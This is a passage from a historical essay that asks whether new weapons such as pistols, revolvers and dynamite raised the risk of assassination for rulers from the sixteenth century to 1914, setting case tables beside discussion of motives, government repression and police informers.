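| 1584 | William of Orange | Balthasar Gérard, a Catholic | Pistol |
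| 1588 | Henri, Duke of Guise | Guards of Henri III | Blades |
| 1589 | Henri III of France | Jacques Clément, a friar | Knife |
| 1610 | Henri IV of France | François Ravaillac, a Catholic | Knife |
| 1617 | Concino Concini, favorite of the French queen mother | Guards of Louis XIII | Pistols |
| 1628 | Duke of Buckingham, chief minister of Charles I | John Felton, an army officer | Knife |

Blades killed five of the ten victims, pistols three and a long gun one. Groups of armed men acting for a king or a faction killed Darnley, Coligny, the younger Guise and Concini. These men had no particular need to hide a weapon, so the four deaths provide little evidence for or against Jardine's thesis.

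In the other six, one man attacked someone more powerful. Guns killed the first three victims, in 1563, 1570 and 1584, and knives killed the last three, in 1589, 1610 and 1628. This is the reverse of the expected order if pistols had been replacing knives, because pistols became more common over those years. Six cases are far too few to establish a trend toward knives, but knives, which had been available for thousands of years, killed the two most important victims of the period, both kings of France.

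Cost may partly explain why these assassins used knives rather than pistols. Wheellocks were intricate and expensive. Clément was a friar, one religious order had asked Ravaillac to leave and another had rejected him, and Felton is said to have paid tenpence for his knife. The people most willing to die in the attempt were often poor, and a knife was good enough if they could get close.

The cultural historian Lindsay Porter says in the Five Books interview *The best books on Assassination* that there were up to 16 attempts on Henri IV before Ravaillac killed him. Ravaillac used a knife, as did Jean Châtel, who cut the king's lip in 1594. If all 16 were serious attempts, only about 6 percent of the attacks on Henri succeeded, but the number probably includes plots that never reached him. Nobody has compiled this period's failed attempts in a way that would let us compare pistols with knives.

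The pistol also did little to help assassins escape. Guards or courtiers killed Jaureguy at the scene, and Poltrot and Gérard were in custody soon after their attacks. Hamilton, who fired a long gun from farther away, escaped to France. A pistol had to be fired from a few paces, which left its user among the victim's guards, so it probably attracted few people who wanted to kill a ruler and live. A weapon that worked from a distance could have attracted them, which is why the drone is a different case.

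### Religious war and the long decline

Dillinger finds that religion was a more important motive for political murder in this period than social grievance. A Catholic who believed a Protestant ruler was a heretic could see killing him as a duty, and Protestants could reason the same way. According to the Publishers Weekly review of *Day of the Assassins*, Michael Burleigh's history of political murder, leaders of the warring churches declared their rivals heretics, which absolved any follower who killed them. Writers on both sides also revived the ancient argument that a subject may kill a tyrant, and printers spread it.

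Revenge connected four of the French killings. The Guise family blamed Coligny for the murder of François in 1563, and François's son Henri had Coligny killed in 1572. King Henri III then had Henri of Guise killed in 1588, and Clément, a Catholic, killed the king the following year. Only François was killed with a pistol. These linked killings fit Eisner's finding that one royal murder raised the risk of another, so the ten deaths in the table amount to fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence.

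Baten and colleagues found a link between religious change and the murder of rulers, and it was among the strongest in Reformation France and England. The Netherlands and Scotland, where William and Moray were killed, were also fighting over religion.

The cluster can be consistent with the long decline in regicide, because only two of its ten victims, Henri III and Henri IV, were reigning monarchs. The others were dukes, ministers, a regent, a consort and the leader of a revolt, most of whom would not appear in a list of kings. Eisner told the University of Cambridge that murdering a monarch to transfer power became very uncommon after the sixteenth century. Kings could therefore have been growing safer from their relatives while other powerful people faced more danger from religious enemies.

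The next period fits Jardine's thesis less well. The historian Franklin Ford identified a "remission" in assassinations from 1650 to 1789, according to the National Humanities Center's page on his 1985 book *Political Murder*. Pistols became easier to buy in those years because the flintlock was simpler and cheaper than the wheellock. Ford also found remissions in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries and during almost four hundred years of the Roman Republic, so the frequency of assassination had risen and fallen over long periods without firearms.

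Some people still tried to kill rulers. Dillinger's list of rulers who escaped assassination includes Oliver Cromwell, Charles II of England, Joseph I of Portugal and Louis XV of France, whom Robert-François Damiens attacked with a penknife in 1757. Gustav III of Sweden died after a nobleman shot him with a pistol in 1792. The remission may therefore have been more a fall in deaths than in attempts.

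### The revolver and Queen Victoria

Like the wheellock pistol, the nineteenth-century revolver allowed surprise attacks, but it could also fire several shots without reloading. Britain is a useful place to look for the revolver's effect because people attacked both George III, who reigned before revolvers were mass-produced, and Queen Victoria, who reigned after. *An Offence New in Its Kind* (2022), a history of attacks on British royalty, describes most of the cases.

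In June 1840 Edward Oxford, aged eighteen, fired two shots at Queen Victoria and Prince Albert near Buckingham Palace. John Francis and William Bean imitated him in 1842. Others threatened or attacked the queen in 1849, 1850 and 1872, and in 1882 Roderick Maclean fired at her carriage at Windsor. None of the shots hit her. Most of the attackers used single-shot pistols, though the one in 1850 used a cane, and only Maclean is known to have used a revolver.

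Victoria faced seven attackers in a reign of 63 years. George III faced five in 60 years, counting a disputed shot at his coach in 1795. Two of the five used guns, the 1795 attacker and James Hadfield, who fired at him in a London theater in 1800. The difference between five and seven could easily be chance, and the three attacks on Victoria in 1840–1842 came before revolvers were common in Britain.

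Several of the seven may not have been serious attempts. Searchers found no bullet after Oxford's shots, and Bean's pistol held mostly paper and tobacco. Getting a pistol and firing it near the queen was cheap and easy, which could raise the number of attacks reported in newspapers without putting her in much more danger.

Contemporaries did not blame the gun for the attacks on Queen Victoria in 1842. Prince Albert wrote a memorandum afterward on why the sovereign was so exposed. He cited Victoria's sex, the spread of democratic ideas and the license of the press, but not weapons. The prime minister, Robert Peel, thought the attackers suffered from "morbid vanity", and that the importance a treason trial gave them almost tempted them to commit the crime. Parliament therefore created a lesser offense that year, punishable by transportation or imprisonment, with the option of a whipping, to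 make attacking the queen less glamorous so that fewer people would want to do it.

Attacks became rarer after 1842, but three in two years was such an unusual run that some decline was likely anyway. The official view of attackers as disturbed young men also needs some caution, since ministers had reason to avoid talk of conspiracy, which had embarrassed earlier governments. Ministers seem to have been right about Maclean, a disappointed poet who had a horror of the color blue and believed that the British people were conspiring to annoy him.

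Imitation did not depend on a new weapon. In 1981 Marcus Sarjeant, influenced by the shootings of John Lennon and Ronald Reagan, fired six blanks near Elizabeth II and was sentenced under the Treason Act 1842.

### Lincoln, Garfield and McKinley

The three presidents Douglas cites are better evidence than the attacks on Victoria that concealable guns made rulers less safe. John Wilkes Booth shot Abraham Lincoln in April 1865, Charles Guiteau shot James Garfield in July 1881, and Leon Czolgosz shot William McKinley in September 1901. All three gunmen carried small guns they could hide, and their victims died.

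Booth's pistol held a single shot, so the revolver cannot explain Lincoln's death. Guiteau and Czolgosz each fired a revolver twice, and in both cases the first bullet did little damage and the second killed the president. This is the clearest evidence that repeat fire made assassins deadlier. But an attacker could already get a second shot by carrying two pistols, as Oxford did in 1840. Richard Lawrence also carried two when he tried to kill Andrew Jackson in 1835, but both misfired, so reliability may have mattered as much as the number of shots.

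No U.S. president died by assassination between 1789 and 1836, when the revolver went into mass production, and three did by 1901. This is weak evidence that the revolver made a difference, because the later period is longer. If three deaths fell at random over the 112 years, all of them would land after 1836 about one time in five. The killings also had quite different political origins. Booth was a Confederate sympathizer acting in the last weeks of the Civil War, Guiteau believed that the government owed him a job, and Czolgosz was an anarchist.

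### What the missing count could hide

Nobody has counted attempts on rulers between 1800 and 1875, so the evidence on the revolver's effect comes from deaths and from a few well-documented countries. Ford thought that assassination increased again after 1815, about twenty years before the revolver. The share of rulers killed did not jump in Western and Central Europe in the nineteenth century, according to Baten and colleagues, and the increase in Italy has a political explanation. The revolver is therefore unlikely to have caused a large rise in deaths, though a large rise in attempts is harder to rule out. Queen Victoria's seven attackers all failed, so a count of murdered rulers would miss them, and there could have been many like them in countries whose newspapers were less free.

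The evidence allows a firmer limit on how much the earlier pistol added to rulers' risk. By the eighteenth century, when pistols were two hundred years old and widely available, a European monarch's annual risk of being murdered was about 0.2 percent, or one murder in 500 years of rule. Even if pistols caused all of these murders, they added at most 0.2 percentage points to the annual risk. If 31 percent of serious attempts succeeded, as with guns since 1875, fewer than one attempt per 100 years of rule would account for all of the murders. If only one in ten succeeded, it would take two attempts per 100 years.

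Assassins might have killed more rulers with pistols if courts had not responded to the weapon. Elizabeth's government tightened its surveillance in the 1580s, but it also faced Catholic plots that would have justified the same measures against men with daggers. It is therefore difficult to attribute either the extra protection or the danger it averted to the pistol.

The pistol most clearly affected the choice of weapon, and that changed only gradually. Anastro and Jaureguy had decided to kill William before they decided to shoot him. Every assassin who has killed an American president used a gun, but in Europe an assassin killed a head of state with a knife as late as 1894. Religious hatred and Philip's reward better explain the number of attempts in the sixteenth century than the pistol does, and Victoria's attackers seem to have been motivated more by notoriety than by any improvement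 in firearms.

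## Did dynamite make rulers less safe?

Bombs killed very few rulers and a great many people nearby. Dynamite went on sale about thirty years after the revolver, and its admirers expected much more from it because it seemed to let a handful of people threaten a state, not just other individuals.

### Why radicals expected so much

Before dynamite was invented, the German radical Karl Heinzen wanted a weapon that would let a few individuals threaten whole crowds of their enemies. He complained in *Murder* (1853) that governments owned gun foundries and powder mills while their opponents had nothing comparable. *Radical Warfare's First "Superweapon"* (Crossland 2021) describes how the Italian nationalist Felice Orsini seemed to supply such a weapon in January 1858, when his group threw three bombs at Napoleon III's carriage in Paris. The bombs killed 8 people and wounded 156, but the emperor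 escaped with a damaged hat. Radicals still admired the weapon, and one of their newspapers called it a badge of the free citizen.

Dynamite was more powerful than Orsini's bombs, and anyone with money could buy it. Boyd Brown, a criminologist, summarizes its spread in an *H-Diplo* roundtable by Law, Avant and colleagues (2021). Alfred Nobel tried to control production through patents and his own factories, but competitors sold as many as 125 varieties. Governments were reluctant to restrict a product that mines and railways needed. Armies had little use for dynamite because it was too violent and unstable for the long-range artillery they wanted. Civilians therefore learned to use it as a weapon before soldiers did.

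Radical newspapers praised dynamite. In December 1880 the Italian anarchist Carlo Cafiero wrote in *Le Révolté*, a French-language paper in Geneva, that "everything is good for us which is not legality". *The Era of Propaganda by the Deed* ranks this article among the most famous definitions of propaganda by the deed, the anarchist idea that a violent act would spread the cause. The German anarchist editor Johann Most promoted dynamite to readers in London and later New York. Albert Parsons, an anarchist on trial in Chicago after someone threw a bomb at police in 1886, told the court that dynamite was democratic because it made everybody equal.

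Frightened people had their own reasons to believe this. Crossland notes that some bomb plots reported in the press were exaggerated or imaginary, so the hopes and fears of the 1880s are not a good guide to what dynamite did.

### Six attacks on Alexander II

The best evidence that dynamite endangered rulers is the death of Tsar Alexander II of Russia. Three gunmen had already failed to kill him, in 1866 (Osborne, *Tsar Alexander II of Russia survives the first of many assassination attempts*) and in 1867 and 1879 (History Is Now Magazine). The People's Will, a revolutionary group founded in 1879 chiefly to kill the tsar, then turned to explosives.

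| Date | Attacker | Weapon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1866 | Dmitri Karakozov | Pistol | Missed, and nearby workmen intervened |
| June 1867 | Antoni Berezowski | Pistol | Hit a horse |
| April 1879 | Alexander Soloviev | Revolver | Missed five times |
| November 1879 | People's Will | Dynamite | Failed to harm him on a train journey |
| February 1880 | People's Will | Dynamite | Killed 11 guards and wounded 56 people in the Winter Palace |
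| March 1881 | People's Will | Thrown bombs | Killed him |

The Winter Palace figures come from Gateway to Russia's *5 times terrorists FAILED to kill the Russian Emperor*. Alexander II was unhurt in that bombing because his dinner guest arrived half an hour late. On March 13, 1881 (March 1 in the calendar Russia then used), the first bomb thrown at his carriage left him almost untouched. He got out, and a second bomb fatally wounded both him and the man who threw it. EBSCO's *Czar Alexander II of Russia Is Assassinated* (2019) identifies that man as a student named Grinevitskii.

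Dynamite killed Alexander after pistols had failed, but chance played a large part in both outcomes. At the lethality rates Jones and Olken found, 31 percent for guns and 7 percent for explosives, a ruler would survive three shootings only about one time in three, and three bombings would kill him only about one time in five.

The attackers had changed as well as the weapon. Karakozov, Berezowski and Soloviev each attacked once and were caught. The People's Will had enough members to try again within months of a failure. A group that determined might eventually have killed the tsar with pistols, so dynamite was only part of the reason it succeeded. Dynamite may still have helped hold the group together by giving its members a plan they believed in, but that would have increased the number of attempts rather than the lethality of each one.

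### The Fenians bombed buildings

The Fenians were Irish nationalists, many of them based in the United States, who wanted to end British rule in Ireland. From 1881 to 1885 they bombed targets in Britain, including the London Underground, Scotland Yard, the Tower of London and the House of Commons. In *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, Jensen (2009) thinks they probably began the first modern terrorist campaign.

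The Fenian dynamite campaign killed no ruler or minister. Wikipedia's *List of terrorist incidents* lists 98 people injured and no deaths except those of three attackers, although most histories record that a bomb at a barracks in Salford killed a boy in January 1881. The Fenians targeted symbolic buildings, often when few people were inside, and mostly did not try to kill leaders, so their campaign is weak evidence about whether dynamite could have killed them.

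Irish militants who did want to kill officials chose knives, although dynamite was available to them. In May 1882, in the middle of the bombing campaign, a group called the Invincibles stabbed Lord Frederick Cavendish, the new chief secretary for Ireland, and his senior civil servant Thomas Burke to death in a Dublin park.

The bombing may even have made British leaders safer. It prompted the government to create the Special Branch, a political police force that also guarded people in high office, and to pass a law on explosives. Jensen credits both with helping Britain against the anarchists in the 1890s, when anarchists attacked no monarch or statesman on British soil. He also credits Britain's stable institutions, popular leaders and large trade unions, so the policing was at most part of the reason. But if the policing helped at all, the Fenian bombing led to a larger share of later attackers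 being stopped.

### Rulers who faced both bombs and guns

Attackers may have saved their bombs for the best-guarded leaders, so it is fairer to compare bombs and guns using people who faced both, such as Alfonso XIII of Spain. In May 1905 an attacker threw a bomb at his carriage in Paris, where he was riding with the French president, Émile Loubet. A year later the anarchist Mateo Morral threw another at his wedding procession in Madrid, killing about two dozen people and wounding more than a hundred, but the king and his bride were unhurt. In 1913 a gunman fired at Alfonso in Madrid and missed.

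Peter Stolypin, Russia's prime minister, survived a bombing of his house in 1906 that killed more than two dozen people. A gunman shot him dead at the Kiev opera in 1911. Archduke Franz Ferdinand survived a bomb and died by a pistol on the same day in 1914. Together with the attacks on Alexander II, the best-known attempts on these four men make a small comparison:

| Target | Attacks with guns | Attacks with bombs |
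|---|---|---|
| Alexander II | 3, none fatal | 3, one fatal |
| Peter Stolypin | 1, fatal | 1, not fatal |
| Alfonso XIII | 1, not fatal | 2, not fatal |
| Franz Ferdinand | 1, fatal | 1, not fatal |
| Total | 2 of 6 fatal | 1 of 7 fatal |

The totals are 33 percent for guns and 14 percent for bombs, so the gap persists even when the target is the same person. But the sample is tiny, and the method leaves out anyone who died in the first attack, such as William McKinley, because nobody could attack him again with a different weapon.

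Bombs and guns differed much more in the harm they did to other people. Orsini's attack, the Winter Palace explosion, the bombing of Alfonso's wedding and the attack on Stolypin's house killed about 70 people, none of them the intended victim. Bombers acted from farther away than gunmen, or left a device and relied on the target being there when it went off. An explosion that missed its target still hit whoever was nearby.

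Eventually some bombers stopped targeting rulers. In September 1893 the anarchist Paulino Pallás threw a bomb at the captain general of Catalonia, who survived, and the authorities executed Pallás. In November Santiago Salvador bombed the audience at Barcelona's opera house in revenge, killing at least thirty people by Crossland's account. *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914* (2015) calls such deadly bombings of cafés, opera houses and religious processions almost unprecedented. Dynamite and other explosives clearly changed what a single attacker could do here, because pistols could not have killed so many strangers so quickly.

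### The count from 1875 to 1913

Jones and Olken list 16 national leaders assassinated between 1875 and 1913. Guns killed eleven of them and explosives killed two, Alexander II and Cincinnatus Leconte, the president of Haiti. Leconte's case is doubtful because he died when munitions blew up in the presidential palace in 1912, and accounts disagree about whether anyone set them off deliberately.

The famous victims missing from the list, such as King Umberto, President Carnot and Empress Elisabeth, mostly died by gun or knife too. By Jensen's count, anarchists or former anarchists killed seven monarchs and heads of state or government between 1894 and 1912, more than any other terrorist group has killed. The seven appear to be these three plus McKinley, Stolypin and the Spanish prime ministers Antonio Cánovas and José Canalejas. Assassins shot five of them and stabbed two, so the movement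 most famous for dynamite apparently killed no head of state or government with it.

Bombs were deadlier to officials just below the top, at least in Russia. They killed the interior minister, Vyacheslav von Plehve, in 1904 and Grand Duke Sergei, the tsar's uncle, in 1905. Neither man would appear on a list of national leaders. Counting all ministers, governors and generals might make dynamite look more dangerous, though it would also add many shootings.

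If explosives had never existed and the bombers had made no other attacks, at most two of the 16 leaders would have lived, and the annual risk would have fallen from 1 percent to roughly 0.9 percent. The actual effect depends on what the bombers would have done instead. About 7 percent of bomb attacks on leaders succeed, compared with 31 percent of gun attacks, so 23 gun attacks kill about as many leaders as 100 bombings. If more than about a quarter of the bombers would otherwise have used guns, dynamite reduced the number of rulers killed. That threshold rises to nearly half if their targets were so well guarded that only 15 percent of gun attacks would have succeeded.

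Nobody knows how many bombers would otherwise have used guns. The People's Will turned to dynamite only months after Soloviev's attempt with a revolver failed, which suggests that some revolutionaries switched from guns to bombs. Others may have become assassins only because a bomb seemed to offer a way to escape, although it often didn't. Grinevitskii and three Fenians died from their own bombs, as did the anarchist Francesco Momo in Barcelona in 1893.

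Dynamite also endangered rulers indirectly. In December 1893 Auguste Vaillant bombed the French parliament, killing nobody, and a court sentenced him to death. Carnot refused to spare him, and anger at this decision helped drive Sante Caserio to stab Carnot the following June. After a bomb hit a religious procession in Barcelona in 1896, the Spanish authorities tortured innocent anarchists, and Michele Angiolillo shot Cánovas in revenge. *No one is safe*, a book chapter on the bombings of the 1890s, likewise places Carnot's murder among the consequences of the promotion of dynamite. A count of assassinations by weapon misses these links. However, both killers were reacting to how governments responded to the bombings, and a harsh response to a strike or a riot could also provoke an assassination. Gaetano Bresci killed Umberto partly to avenge protesters whom the Italian army had shot in Milan.

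### Cronin's argument

*Power to the People* (2020), by the international security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, makes the strongest modern case that dynamite armed the weak. Cronin distinguishes closed from open technological revolutions. In a closed one, governments and specialists control access to expensive inventions such as nuclear weapons (Cronin 2020, *Technology and Strategic Surprise*). In an open one, ordinary people can buy new inventions, adapt them and combine them in ways their makers did not foresee. She considers the late nineteenth century an open period and the present another.

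Cronin's theory of lethal empowerment predicts which inventions violent groups will adopt. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes 2020) lists the traits she identifies. Such groups look for weapons that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, and effective. It also helps if a weapon suits many situations, works well with other new technologies and has symbolic power. Dynamite had most of these traits. In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, Cronin argues that dynamite and the mass-market newspaper were responsible for the birth of modern terrorism in Europe.

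Cronin's main evidence is a collection of 1,291 reported bombings, the vast majority of which took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This fits the theory but tests it only loosely, because a circle of that radius covers about 70,000 square miles, more than the area of England. Factories also stood near the mines, railways and cities that bought their products, which had large workforces and bitter labor disputes. Judging the figure requires knowing what share of the population lived within 150 miles of a factory. The evidence would be stronger if bombings increased in a region soon after a factory opened there, compared with similar regions that had none.

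The American figures suggest that a count of bombings is a poor measure of the danger to rulers. Hammes reports that anarchists and unionists carried out 216 bombings in the United States between 1867 and 1934, or about three a year. None of them killed a president, while gunmen killed two. The count must also omit many bombings, because *The New York Times* reported in 1908 that Chicago alone had one a month, a pace that would have produced 216 in eighteen years. The deadliest American example, a bomb in a crowd on Wall Street in 1920, killed 30 people and wounded more than 300.

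Ideas of terrorist violence also came before the weapon. Cronin traces propaganda by the deed to the Italian revolutionary Carlo Pisacane in 1857, ten years before Nobel's patent, and Orsini attacked Napoleon III in 1858. This does not refute Cronin, since dynamite could have made an existing idea much easier to act on, but it counts against the stronger claim that dynamite created modern terrorism. Jennifer Spindel, another reviewer in the roundtable, asks why particular ideologies took hold when they did, which a theory about weapons cannot explain alone.

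The political scientist Deborah Avant raised the more damaging question for assassination when she asked why Cronin had chosen dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle rather than other small arms. Avant called this a quibble, and Cronin replied that she had discussed revolvers and many other guns but wanted to explain the two weapons that did most to change political violence. Cronin's choice makes sense for a history of terrorism and insurgency, but a history of assassination between 1875 and 1913 would have to begin with the handgun.

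Cronin's general theory could still hold for the revolver, which was also a cheap commercial product, easy to carry and simple to use, and was used to kill McKinley, Umberto and Cánovas. On this reading, openly sold inventions did arm assassins, but dynamite was the wrong example. However, the revolver's effect on how often rulers died is hard to detect in the counts. Cronin's theory is much better supported as an explanation of which weapons small groups adopt, and of how they came to threaten crowds, than as an explanation of how many leaders they kill.

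## Why did the assassinations of 1878–1914 rise and then fall?

The anarchists who killed rulers mostly used revolvers and knives, which people had been able to buy for decades or centuries, so the arrival of a new weapon cannot explain why the killings came when they did. Better explanations are why people wanted to kill rulers and how governments treated those people.

The seven rulers and consorts whom anarchists or former anarchists killed between 1894 and 1912 died for quite different reasons:

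| Year | Victim | Killer | Stated or likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1894 | Sadi Carnot, president of France | Sante Caserio | Carnot refused to spare a condemned anarchist |
| 1897 | Antonio Cánovas, prime minister of Spain | Michele Angiolillo | Torture of prisoners in Barcelona |
| 1898 | Empress Elisabeth of Austria | Luigi Lucheni | Revenge for his own unhappy life |
| 1900 | Umberto I, king of Italy | Gaetano Bresci | Troops shot protesters in Milan |
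| 1901 | William McKinley, US president | Leon Czolgosz | Treatment of strikers and of Filipino rebels |
| 1911 | Peter Stolypin, prime minister of Russia | Dmitri Bogrov | Anarchists threatened to kill him for informing |
| 1912 | José Canalejas, prime minister of Spain | Manuel Pardiñas | Uncertain, but Canalejas had cracked down on the anarchist press and unions |

Many more people died in attacks on cafés, processions and lesser officials. Jensen counted at least 160 deaths outside Russia between 1880 and 1914. His later article, *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914*, gives more than 220, perhaps because it starts two years earlier and includes attacks by alleged anarchists. It also counts eight rulers or consorts among the dead. The eighth is probably King George I of Greece, whom an alleged anarchist shot in 1913.

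The Russian figures are much less certain. In 2009 Jensen cited the historian Anna Geifman's estimate that anarchists committed at least half of the 4,000 political murders of 1906 and 1907. In 2015 he wrote that the worldwide total, including Russia, might be over 1,000. By either estimate, anarchists killed several times as many people in Russia as in the rest of the world.

Five of the seven rulers were killed in just over seven years, and then none were killed for ten. Seven deaths are too few to be sure that this was a wave that rose and fell. If the five killings between Carnot's and Canalejas's had fallen at random, there would have been at least one gap of ten years or more about 12 percent of the time. Anarchists also kept attacking leaders during the gap, including King Leopold II of Belgium in 1902, the Spanish prime minister Antonio Maura in 1904, Alfonso XIII in 1905 and 1906,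 and presidents of Argentina in 1905 and 1908. All five men survived. Jones and Olken still put the annual risk for national leaders at about 1 percent in the 1910s. After 1901, anarchist violence fell in particular countries, above all France and Italy, but the danger to leaders in general did not.

### Doctrine, newspapers and migration

Propaganda by the deed began as a theory of insurrection. *The Era of Propaganda by the Deed* recounts that Italian anarchists tried to start a rising in the south of their country in 1877, and that in 1881 a congress of revolutionaries in London called for deeds as well as words and recommended the "technical and chemical sciences". But Carnot was not murdered until thirteen years after the congress, and most anarchists rejected such attacks from the mid-1890s, just when assassinations of rulers were becoming frequent. Johann Most, who had done much to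 promote dynamite, was already lamenting the anarchist's image as a bomb thrower in 1888.

An unpopular doctrine could still have mattered, because a single believer could carry out an assassination. *The Pre-1914 Anarchist “Lone Wolf” Terrorist and Governmental Responses* (Jensen, 2014) attributes fewer than a handful of the hundreds of violent anarchist incidents to large conspiracies, and the rest to individuals or very small groups.

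Newspapers told these individuals that they were part of something larger. A week before Bresci shot King Umberto, an Italian anarchist named Carboni Sperandio killed his foreman and himself in Paterson, New Jersey, where Bresci had lived. *Anarchist Terrorism and American National Security, 1881-1903* (Noonan, 2019) describes the press coverage. The New York Times reported that a letter on Sperandio's body described anarchists in Milan drawing lots to choose the king's killer. The Paterson anarchists denied that the letter existed. A Trenton newspaper then printed a claim that the group had also chosen a man to kill McKinley.

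In May 1901 Czolgosz asked the treasurer of an anarchist group in Cleveland about a rumor that comrades had selected Bresci and were plotting something similar. The treasurer denied it, and Czolgosz admitted, in Jensen's account, that he had read the story in "some capitalist paper". Four months later he shot McKinley. This is good evidence that sensational reporting encouraged an assassin, but Czolgosz already had a grievance, having lost his job and been blacklisted after a strike in 1893. He also seems to have believed, wrongly, that he was dying of syphilis, so he may have thought he had little to lose.

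Jensen's *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914* mostly rejects the Italian newspapers' preferred explanation, which was migration. La Tribuna of Rome, for example, claimed in 1902 that the famous Italian assassins had learned their anarchism abroad. Of 27 Italian anarchists involved in attacks between 1881 and 1914, 15 had lived abroad, but only three or four had become anarchists there. Emigrants were a large share of Italian anarchists in any case. Buenos Aires alone had perhaps 5,000 to 6,000 of them, compared with 9,000 to 10,000 in all of Italy, but before the war it produced only one clear case of a terrorist, Francesco Momo.

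Migration probably mattered more because it took people out of sight of the police. Nobody was watching Bresci in Paterson, where the police chief believed there were no anarchists. In the formula for serious attempts, migration did little to increase the number of would-be killers but increased the share whom nobody stopped.

### Revenge

Caserio, Angiolillo and Bresci each blamed a particular act by the government whose leader he killed. Argentina is a useful check on whether government actions provoked attacks, because its large anarchist community was peaceful until the government's policy changed. The authorities began a harsh crackdown on immigrants and unions in 1902, and the first attacks in Buenos Aires came in 1905. In May 1909 police under Ramón Falcón killed twelve workers at a demonstration, and that November an eighteen-year-old anarchist, Simón Radowitzky, killed Falcón. Radowitzky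 was already a radical when he arrived from Russia, so the crackdown may have influenced his choice of target more than it radicalized him.

Assassins also have reason to claim noble motives. Bresci told the court that he had first thought of killing the king in 1895, three years before the Milan shootings he said he was avenging. He blamed the earlier idea on state bloodshed too, during the suppression of unrest in Sicily. Angiolillo's account is easier to believe because a witness saw him meet a torture victim in London before he left for Spain.

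### Four countries with the same weapons

People could get revolvers, knives and dynamite in Britain, Italy, Spain and Russia, so the large differences in violence among these countries must have other causes.

| Country | How the government responded | Anarchist violence |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Tolerated exiles and unions, watched suspects | Almost none |
| Italy, 1890s | Mass arrests and military tribunals | Bombings and the murder of the king |
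| Italy, 1900–1914 | Allowed unions and strikes, expanded police intelligence, limited publicity | Nearly disappeared |
| Spain | Mass arrests, torture and military trials | A lull from 1897, then renewed attacks from 1903 |
| Russia | Harsh repression, then loss of control in 1905 | None before 1905, then mass killing |

Jensen thinks Britain's large unions did more than its stable institutions to limit anarchist violence. By 1900, according to Jensen, they had more than twice as many members as German unions and four times as many as French ones. They gave British workers other ways to press their demands. Jensen also credits the police with preventing several anarchist bombings. But many of London's anarchists were refugees, who had good reason not to endanger their asylum. Russian revolutionaries in Paris likewise rarely attacked French targets.

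In 1909 an Indian engineering student shot dead Sir Curzon Wyllie, an India Office official, as he left a meeting in London. Britain still had strong unions and capable detectives, but unions could do nothing about a grievance against British rule in India. The killing suggests that Britain was calm in the 1890s in good part because anarchists had no local cause they would kill for, and not only because of its policing.

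Spain took the opposite course. In June 1896 a bomb killed twelve people in a religious procession in Barcelona. According to Jensen, the police found no evidence of who threw it, so the government imposed martial law for six months and arrested more than 400 people, including republicans and critics of the church. Guards tortured prisoners, and a secret military court condemned to death five men who were almost certainly innocent. Many historians now suspect that a French anarchist who fled to Argentina threw the bomb. The government also badly damaged the Catalan labor movement, which had given discontented workers a peaceful outlet.

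After Cánovas's murder, anarchist attacks in Spain stopped for more than five years, which fits poorly with the view that repression always produces more violence. Jensen attributes the lull partly to police repression and partly to economic recovery, some laws that favored workers, and shorter sentences for the surviving prisoners. The attacks resumed in January 1903, only months after the government had repealed the harsh anti-anarchist law of 1896, which also fits poorly with that view. Jensen blames the resumption on continued torture and restrictions on unions.

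There were about 80 explosions in Barcelona between 1903 and 1909. In 1909 a general strike there turned into five days of street fighting. Police and soldiers killed at least 200 people, and the government executed five more, including the anarchist educator Francisco Ferrer, who became a martyr across Europe. Pardiñas shot Canalejas in 1912.

Italy's government had been nearly as harsh in the 1890s, but it changed course after Umberto's murder. Giovanni Giolitti, first as interior minister and then as prime minister, allowed unions to grow and workers to strike, and refused to pass special laws against anarchists. When Antonio D'Alba tried to kill King Victor Emmanuel III in 1912, Giolitti avoided the word "anarchist" and kept D'Alba's picture out of most newspapers. He portrayed such attackers as delinquents or psychopaths. The criminologist Cesare Lombroso had made this view respectable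 by arguing that anarchist assassins were often insane or diseased from birth. Scientists later discredited his theory, but it may have helped make assassination less glamorous.

Russia had no anarchist terrorism before the revolution of 1905, although other revolutionaries had used dynamite there since 1879. Killings multiplied when the central government lost control of much of the country. Russia's police agency abroad was the largest of any state's, so a big intelligence service was not enough to prevent the violence.

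The United States offers only limited evidence that restraint worked. After McKinley's murder, police held more than fifty suspects in Chicago and mobs drove anarchist families out of several towns. But Congress did little beyond passing an immigration law in 1903, under which the government excluded or expelled only about fifty people before 1919. Jensen argues that this mild response created no martyrs. No anarchist killed another president, but none had killed one before McKinley either. Anarchist explosives killed at least 52 people there between 1914 and 1920, so any benefit of the mild response did not last.

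### What informers could and could not do

Police relied on informers because anarchists did not carry membership cards and most countries did not require passports. An informer could join a group, learn its plans and warn the police. In 1874 spies among the followers of the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin helped the Italian police arrest the leaders of a planned revolt before it began. But informers needed a group to join. After bombs killed two people in Rome in 1894, the police never found out who had planted them.

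Until 1900 Italy had only one policeman posted abroad to coordinate informers, Ettore Sernicoli in Paris. Within two years of Umberto's murder it had sent officers to New York, Buenos Aires, Brazil, London and Egypt. By 1908 it had others in Switzerland, in several French cities and in Vermont, where Italian anarchists worked as stonecutters. Jensen thinks that this network and better police work at home probably prevented several assassinations:

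- **1906:** Police found bombs in an anarchist barber's shop in Ancona. Two weeks later they found three more near a railway line on which the king was due to travel.
- **1911:** Italian consuls in Geneva and New York helped the police to arrest three anarchists in Genoa and Turin before the king visited an exhibition. Two of the three had arms and explosives.

The network abroad was of little use against D'Alba, who had never lived outside Italy. Some other plots the police claimed to have stopped are also doubtful, because their own agents had encouraged them.

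Elsewhere, police money and agents contributed to real attacks. Ettore Prina, an Italian officer in London, recruited the anarchist Gennaro Rubino as an informer. The police later dismissed Rubino, who in 1902 used money from Prina to buy a revolver and travel to Brussels, where he fired three shots at Leopold II. In 1903 a captain in the Spanish civil guard organized a bomb plot so that he could impress his superiors by foiling it. Joan Rull, a former anarchist in Barcelona, took money to help the authorities find bombs and planted some of them himself. He was arrested in 1907 and later executed.

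Bogrov's case was the most damaging. He was a double agent in Russia, and when his former comrades found out that he worked for the police, they threatened to kill him unless he killed a senior official. In September 1911 the police gave him a ticket to the gala performance at the Kiev opera where he shot Stolypin.

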